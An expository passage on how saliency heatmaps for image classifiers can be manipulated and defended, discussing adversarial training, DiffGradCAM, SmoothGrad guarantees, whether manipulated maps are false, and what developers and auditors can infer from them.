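In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023) point out a weakness of penalising second derivatives. Software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so only the gradient's direction matters. Suppose two similar pictures have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing all the model's scores by 10 also divides the second derivatives and the distance between the gradients by 10, but the displayed heatmaps remain just as different. Joo and colleagues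 therefore penalise both the distance and the angle between the gradients of neighbouring pictures. They report more robust heatmaps on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet without a significant loss of accuracy.

Developers use adversarial training to protect the predictions, but it also changes the heatmaps. The maps become sparse, meaning that a few pixels have large values and most have values near zero. The reason is easiest to see for a score that is a weighted sum. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, they can lower the score by

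$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots)$$

For the four-pixel classifier and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 0.6. Training against such attacks thus penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push many of them to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* proves that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, training favours accurate classifiers with low complexity and a small sum of absolute derivatives as the data and the number of neurons grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at suitable rates. The proof uses a training objective that exactly matches adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

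A sparse map isn't necessarily harder to manipulate. If pixels 2 and 3 are always equal and their weights must add up to 4, the weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all have the same sum of absolute values. The penalty rules out (1004, −1000), but it doesn't determine which of the two pixels the map marks. Small gradients can be a disadvantage, because the curvature in Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem equals a second derivative divided by the length of the gradient. If training shortens the gradient more than it reduces the second derivatives, the gradient's direction becomes less stable.

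*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also found that adversarial training can make maps less stable in one respect. It compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals.

The researchers measured sparsity with the Gini index, and a higher value means that fewer pixels hold most of the importance. They measured output-side stability by how much the map changes relative to how much the class scores change, so a lower value means a more stable map. The table lists the SimpleGrad results in the order ordinary, adversarial, and adversarial with smoothing. ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet.

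| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Gini index | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Change relative to scores | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered about 65 percent of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and 79 percent on ImageNette, but only 5 percent on CIFAR-10. Few developers would accept the accompanying loss of accuracy just to get a steadier heatmap. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost 30 on ImageNette, mostly because of adversarial training.

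When random noise was added to the image, adversarially trained networks produced more stable maps than ordinary networks, and smoothing helped further. Random noise is a much weaker test than a search for the most damaging change, as Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks showed. In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58 percent found the maps from the smoothed networks the most comprehensible. This supports using the maps as pictures, but it isn't evidence that they resist manipulation.

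None of this training protects users from the developer. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained network without making it less robust, so an auditor who tested only its robustness would have found nothing wrong.

### Comparing class scores

DiffGradCAM, which Piland and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a defence for Grad-CAM against altered models. It calculates the weights of the feature maps from the difference between one class score and a summary of the others:

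$$\Delta^c=S_c-b(\text{other scores})$$

The summary $b$ can be the mean of the other scores, their maximum, or the logarithm of the mean of their exponentials. With the last choice, $\Delta^c$ equals the log-odds of the class, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, plus a constant, so it explains the predicted probability directly.

If a developer adds the same function to every class score, the function cancels in all three versions. This blocks Lerma and Lucas's manipulation of VGG19. Inflating a single score does alter the differences, although Piland and colleagues write that it doesn't. If the scores are 6 and 4, raising the first to 9 changes the difference from 2 to 5.

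They tested the defence on networks fine-tuned with the frame-shaped target maps described earlier, which they call Salience-Hoax Activation Maps (SHAMs). The table gives the mean squared difference between the ImageNet heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, so lower values mean the maps changed less. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position in a feature map separately when averaging the gradients.

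| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-mean-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

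On the first three networks, the mean version of DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it did slightly worse. A user could replace Grad-CAM with it with little drawback, because its maps on unmanipulated networks were almost the same as Grad-CAM's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001, and it takes no longer to compute, at about 50 milliseconds per map.

The frame is the same for every class, so fine-tuning may produce it mainly through a term that all the class scores share. Subtracting the mean of the other scores would remove that term. This could explain the good results on three networks, but not the one on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

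A method can get low values in this test without comparing classes. Grad-CAM++ explains a single class score, yet on the first three networks it changed about as little as the mean version of DiffGradCAM, and adding the comparison improved it only slightly. A low value doesn't prove that a heatmap is good, since a method that returned the same map for every model would score zero.

More importantly, the fine-tuning didn't target DiffGradCAM. The four-pixel classifier shows what an attacker who knew about DiffGradCAM could do. In the earlier two-class example, suppose the attacker adds the constant feature map (0, 0, 0, 10) from the previous section to the first class score only and adjusts the bias to cancel its effect, so the scores stay at 6 and 5. In the difference between the scores, the original feature map has an average weight of 0 and the new one has a weight of 100. DiffGradCAM therefore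 returns (0, 0, 0, 1000), which marks only the black pixel.

This attack does not change the scores or probabilities for any picture, so no method of combining the scores can prevent it. The weakness is in how Grad-CAM uses the feature maps.

### Guarantees and independent tests

SmoothGrad has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any network, but it is too weak to be useful for photographs. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of copies is unlimited, and no derivative of the score ever exceeds $M$ in absolute value. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance $r$, each value in the SmoothGrad map changes by at most

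$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{M\,r}{\sigma}$$

because the noisy copies of the two pictures largely overlap. Any two derivatives between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most $2M$ anyway, so the limit is informative only if $r$ is below about $2.5\sigma$. With brightness from 0 to 1 and $\sigma=0.2$, that is a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, it allows a change of about 0.0013 per value, a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

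The curvature theorem also limits how much an attacker can change a heatmap made with beta smoothing, but that limit cannot be calculated for a particular photograph without the theorem's constant for the trained network.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the defences. Piland and colleagues designed both DiffGradCAM and the SHAMs they tested it on. The teams that proposed beta smoothing and the manifold projection share four members, and each team attacked its own defence. SmoothGrad has somewhat more independent support, from two groups that did not invent it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it made manipulation with altered pictures harder, and Heo and colleagues found the same for manipulation with an altered model.

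## Whether a manipulated heatmap is false

Researchers often take the manipulation experiments as evidence against heatmaps. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), which manipulates heatmaps for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, says that such results challenge the assumption that explanations reflect a model's reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

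1. The manipulation left the prediction unchanged, so the model's reasons are unchanged too.
2. The heatmap changed.
3. Two different heatmaps can't both be correct about the same reasons, so at least one is wrong.

The experiments clearly show that the heatmaps changed. The other two steps can be disputed, because a model can reach the same prediction in a different way, and two different heatmaps can both be correct.

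### The same prediction for different reasons

Swapping the weights of pixels 2 and 3 in the four-pixel classifier doesn't change the score of any picture in which the two pixels are equal. But the classifier now uses pixel 3 instead of pixel 2, so its SimpleGrad and LRP maps should change. The old and new maps are each correct for their own classifier.

The argument is stronger for the constant feature map, which doesn't change how the score depends on the pixels. But the Grad-CAM map now marks only the black fourth pixel, which contributed nothing to the score.

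Someone can instead alter the picture and leave the model unchanged. In the earlier example $x_1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$, pixel 2 contributes nothing to the score for (1, 0.49) and 0.02 for (0.98, 0.51). The change in the SimpleGrad map from (1, 0) to (1, 2) therefore reflects a real difference. But a viewer who read the map's values as contributions would greatly overestimate this difference, because pixel 2 supplies only 2 percent of the second score.

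A more basic objection is that a model may not have one set of reasons for a heatmap to get right. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. They discuss tables of personal data, not images, but the same problem arises for pixels, as the product 2 × 3 = 6 showed. If they are right, two different maps of one decision needn't contradict each other, and no map is the only correct one.

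### Removing pixels from the manipulated model

Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed the model's reasoning along with its heatmaps. They used AOPC, the average fall in the score as pixels are removed in a given order, to compare an ordinary DenseNet121 with a copy that had undergone Top-k fooling of Grad-CAM. For each model, they removed pixels from 10,000 validation pictures in three orders: by the original model's heatmap, by the manipulated model's heatmap, and at random.

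Removing pixels in the order of the original heatmap affected the original and manipulated models almost equally. Removing them in the order of the manipulated heatmap affected both models much less, even less than removing them in random order. Heo and colleagues conclude that the manipulated model still relies on similar parts of the picture and that its new heatmap is a "wrong" interpretation.

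Removing regions in the original order has nearly the same effect as before, which is good evidence that the model still relies on roughly the same regions. If it had switched to other evidence, removing the old evidence should have lowered its score less. But the curves are averages, so differences between individual pictures could cancel out. Grad-CAM's grid is also too coarse to show whether the model switched from an animal's ears to its eyes. ImageNet pictures often show one large object, so any accurate classifier's score might fall at a similar rate as the object is removed. The same test on a separately trained network would show how strong this evidence is, but the published graph doesn't include one.

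The worse-than-random result is weaker evidence, because Top-k fooling lowers the values of the pixels that the original heatmap ranked highest. Those pixels therefore tend to be removed late in the new order, and if the model still relies on them, its score will also fall late. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, if removed pixels turn black, moving pixels 1 and 2 to the end of LRP's order reduces the AOPC from 4.4 to 1.6 or 2.0, below the random average of 3.0.

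The manipulated heatmap may be correct about the network's last feature maps. In a DenseNet, Grad-CAM shows how much each position in these maps adds to the class score, leaving out negative values, but each position depends on a wide area of pixels. Fine-tuning could have moved the evidence about an object to positions beside it, while the class score still depended on the object's own pixels. The error would then come from enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image and treating each position as a place in the image. Heo and colleagues didn't test this.

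The experiment tested one architecture and one type of fooling. It shows that a heatmap can change a great deal while the model keeps relying on similar regions, but not that this happened in the other manipulated models. For example, the Active fooling of LRP on VGG19 lowered accuracy on fire engines, so that model may well have changed how it recognises them.

### Correct maps that mislead

SimpleGrad maps of the original and altered pictures each correctly measure the network's sensitivity at that picture. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the large difference between the maps to the network's fragility, and they don't think their attacks show that the heatmap methods are broken. They add that their results don't make explanations meaningless, just as attacks on predictions don't make neural networks useless.

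The same defence applies to an altered model. The SimpleGrad map of the manipulated loan classifier is (0.9, 400.1, −1000) for gender, income and taxes, which are the classifier's true derivatives. Raising income by 0.01 while taxes stay fixed would raise the score by about 4, but no real applicant can do this because taxes rise with income. Among real applicants, going from the lowest income to the highest raises the score by only 0.1, while being a man instead of a woman raises it by 1.8. The map is correct, but it is a mistake to read its sensitivities as the reasons for the bank's decisions.

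LRP's rules define relevance, so no separate measurement of relevance could prove a map wrong. If the software follows the rules, the map is correct by definition, before and after a manipulation. Checking conservation doesn't reveal the manipulation, since the contributions in the loan example have the same total before and after it. But a rule that gave every pixel an equal share of the score would also be correct in this sense. An LRP map is useful only if it supports some further claim, such as that removing the marked pixels would lower the score, and that claim can be false.

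Grad-CAM is meant to show which regions a network uses as evidence. The constant feature map makes it fail at that, even though software can compute the formula correctly for any model.

A heatmap can also accurately show what affects a class score but misrepresent what affects the decision. When Lerma and Lucas added activations from the top left corner to every class score, each score depended more on that corner, but the probabilities didn't. Piland and colleagues likewise warn that explaining a single class score can be misleading about the model's decision.

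| Manipulated map | What is true of the model | What a viewer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleGrad, loan classifier | The score is very sensitive to income if taxes stay fixed | Income affects real decisions more than gender |
| LRP, loan classifier | Income adds 200.05 and taxes subtract 200 | Both matter more than gender |
| Grad-CAM, constant feature map | The weighted sum of feature maps is highest at pixel 4 | Pixel 4 is the main evidence for the class |
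| Grad-CAM, same term added to every score | Each class score depends on the corner | The corner influenced the choice between classes |

### Whether correctness is enough

Viering and colleagues agree that Grad-CAM isn't "broken" for normally trained models, since nobody designed it for manipulated ones. But they argue that their altered networks are valid models that classify about as well as the original, so they should have a valid explanation too. They cite Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks with identical outputs get the same explanation. Grad-CAM fails this requirement even when implemented correctly.

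They also worry that ordinary training could accidentally produce a network for which Grad-CAM fails, which would affect honest developers too, although the paper gives no example of this. They want researchers to work out which assumptions a user should check.

Viering and colleagues ask whether the requirement should extend to networks whose predictions are very similar but not identical. SimpleGrad couldn't meet this broader requirement, because a small, rapid wave can change the gradient a lot while hardly changing the score. If agreement on real pictures were enough for the requirement to apply, the classifier that uses pixel 2 would need the same map as the one that uses pixel 3, which would hide a real difference between them.

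Anders and colleagues argue more narrowly that heatmaps should not serve as proof that a decision process is fair and sensible. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether manipulated maps are false. Suppose half of all classifiers are biased, and the heatmap looks harmless for 90 percent of the fair ones and 10 percent of the biased ones. A harmless-looking map then lowers the probability of bias from 50 to 10 percent. If the developers of biased classifiers manipulate them until 90 percent have harmless-looking maps, the probability stays at 50 percent, and the auditor learns nothing from the map.

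The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a related proof. If an explanation method meets certain natural conditions, someone can construct data and classifiers for which the method can't be used to distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. According to the review, this limits what such methods can guarantee but doesn't rule out useful audits.

### The developer

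The risk of manipulation depends on who supplies the model and why. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A developer debugging their own model is in a cooperative context. Nobody has trained the model to produce a particular heatmap, so the manipulation experiments give the developer little reason to distrust its heatmaps, although their other weaknesses remain.

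Developers often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with the task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists medical imaging examples such as text markers, chest drains and surgical marks on the skin. It criticises most heatmap analyses for judging pictures one at a time and assuming that a person can see the shortcut, and proposes a numerical comparison instead. *RoentMod* (2025) says that heatmaps have exposed visible shortcuts, but that experts have to review large sets of maps to find them.

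The choice of method can affect how faithful a heatmap is even when no one is trying to mislead. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses heatmaps to check whether classifiers of semiconductor wafers rely on real defects. It reports that measured faithfulness varied by more than a factor of two depending on how well the method fitted the network's design.

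A developer can treat the heatmap as a hypothesis and test it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups recurring patterns in attribution maps, then intervenes on the marked regions inside the trained model to see whether its performance changes. If it does, the developer has evidence beyond the heatmap.

Some developers can't rule out that their model was manipulated. Viering and colleagues point out that many people outsource training or fine-tune someone else's model, and that an attacker could republish a manipulated model as an improved version. A developer who downloads a model from an unknown source has as much reason for caution as an auditor.

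### The auditor

An auditor often receives a model from a party that wants it to pass. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has no incentive to give the applicant an explanation that would help them contest the decision. Viering and colleagues suggest that a company might manipulate heatmaps so that it can distribute a model without revealing how it works.

Bordt and colleagues show that a provider can influence an explanation through its choice of method, settings, model and reference data, so it may not need to manipulate anything. On a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. A provider could likewise influence a heatmap by choosing among LRP's rules or Grad-CAM's layers, and each choice could look reasonable.

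Bordt and colleagues therefore advise auditors to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions. An auditor must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and can use the same access to test directly for discrimination. Seeing the code and training data would let the auditor rule out crude manipulation, but there would still be no uniquely correct explanation to compare against. This advice fits the loan example, where changing only the applicant's gender reveals the bias that the heatmap hides. It is less complete for images, because an auditor may not know which feature to change. A heatmap that the auditor computes could still suggest where to look.

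Direct tests can also be manipulated. A common fairness audit compares the share of positive decisions in two groups and flags the provider if the difference is too large. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider can manipulate this audit when the auditor can only query the model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

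The interested party may also control the picture instead of the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines whether a heatmap can serve as evidence alongside a detector's verdict on photos in online marketplaces. People there have a reason to submit fakes, and a platform must justify rejecting a photo if the user appeals. The paper's first detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out data but 0.7254 after the researchers re-encoded the synthetic pictures, so it had apparently learned to recognise how the files were compressed.

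The researchers also compared heatmaps with random maps. For one detector, which called almost every edited picture real, no heatmap did distinguishably better than a random map. For the detector they finally chose, 12 of 17 did. A platform would need to run this check before using a heatmap in a dispute, but passing it wouldn't rule out that the user had altered the photograph to change the map.

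Access to the code and training data would help an auditor detect some altered models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that such access exposes manual changes to a model's parameters, assuming that the developer avoids outright lies for fear of penalties. The code should also show any heatmap penalty in the fine-tuning objective. Cherry-picking is harder to detect. A developer could train many networks honestly and submit the one with the most acceptable heatmaps, and an auditor who retrained it with the same code and data would find nothing wrong. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that an auditor can check whether they chose the submitted model that way.
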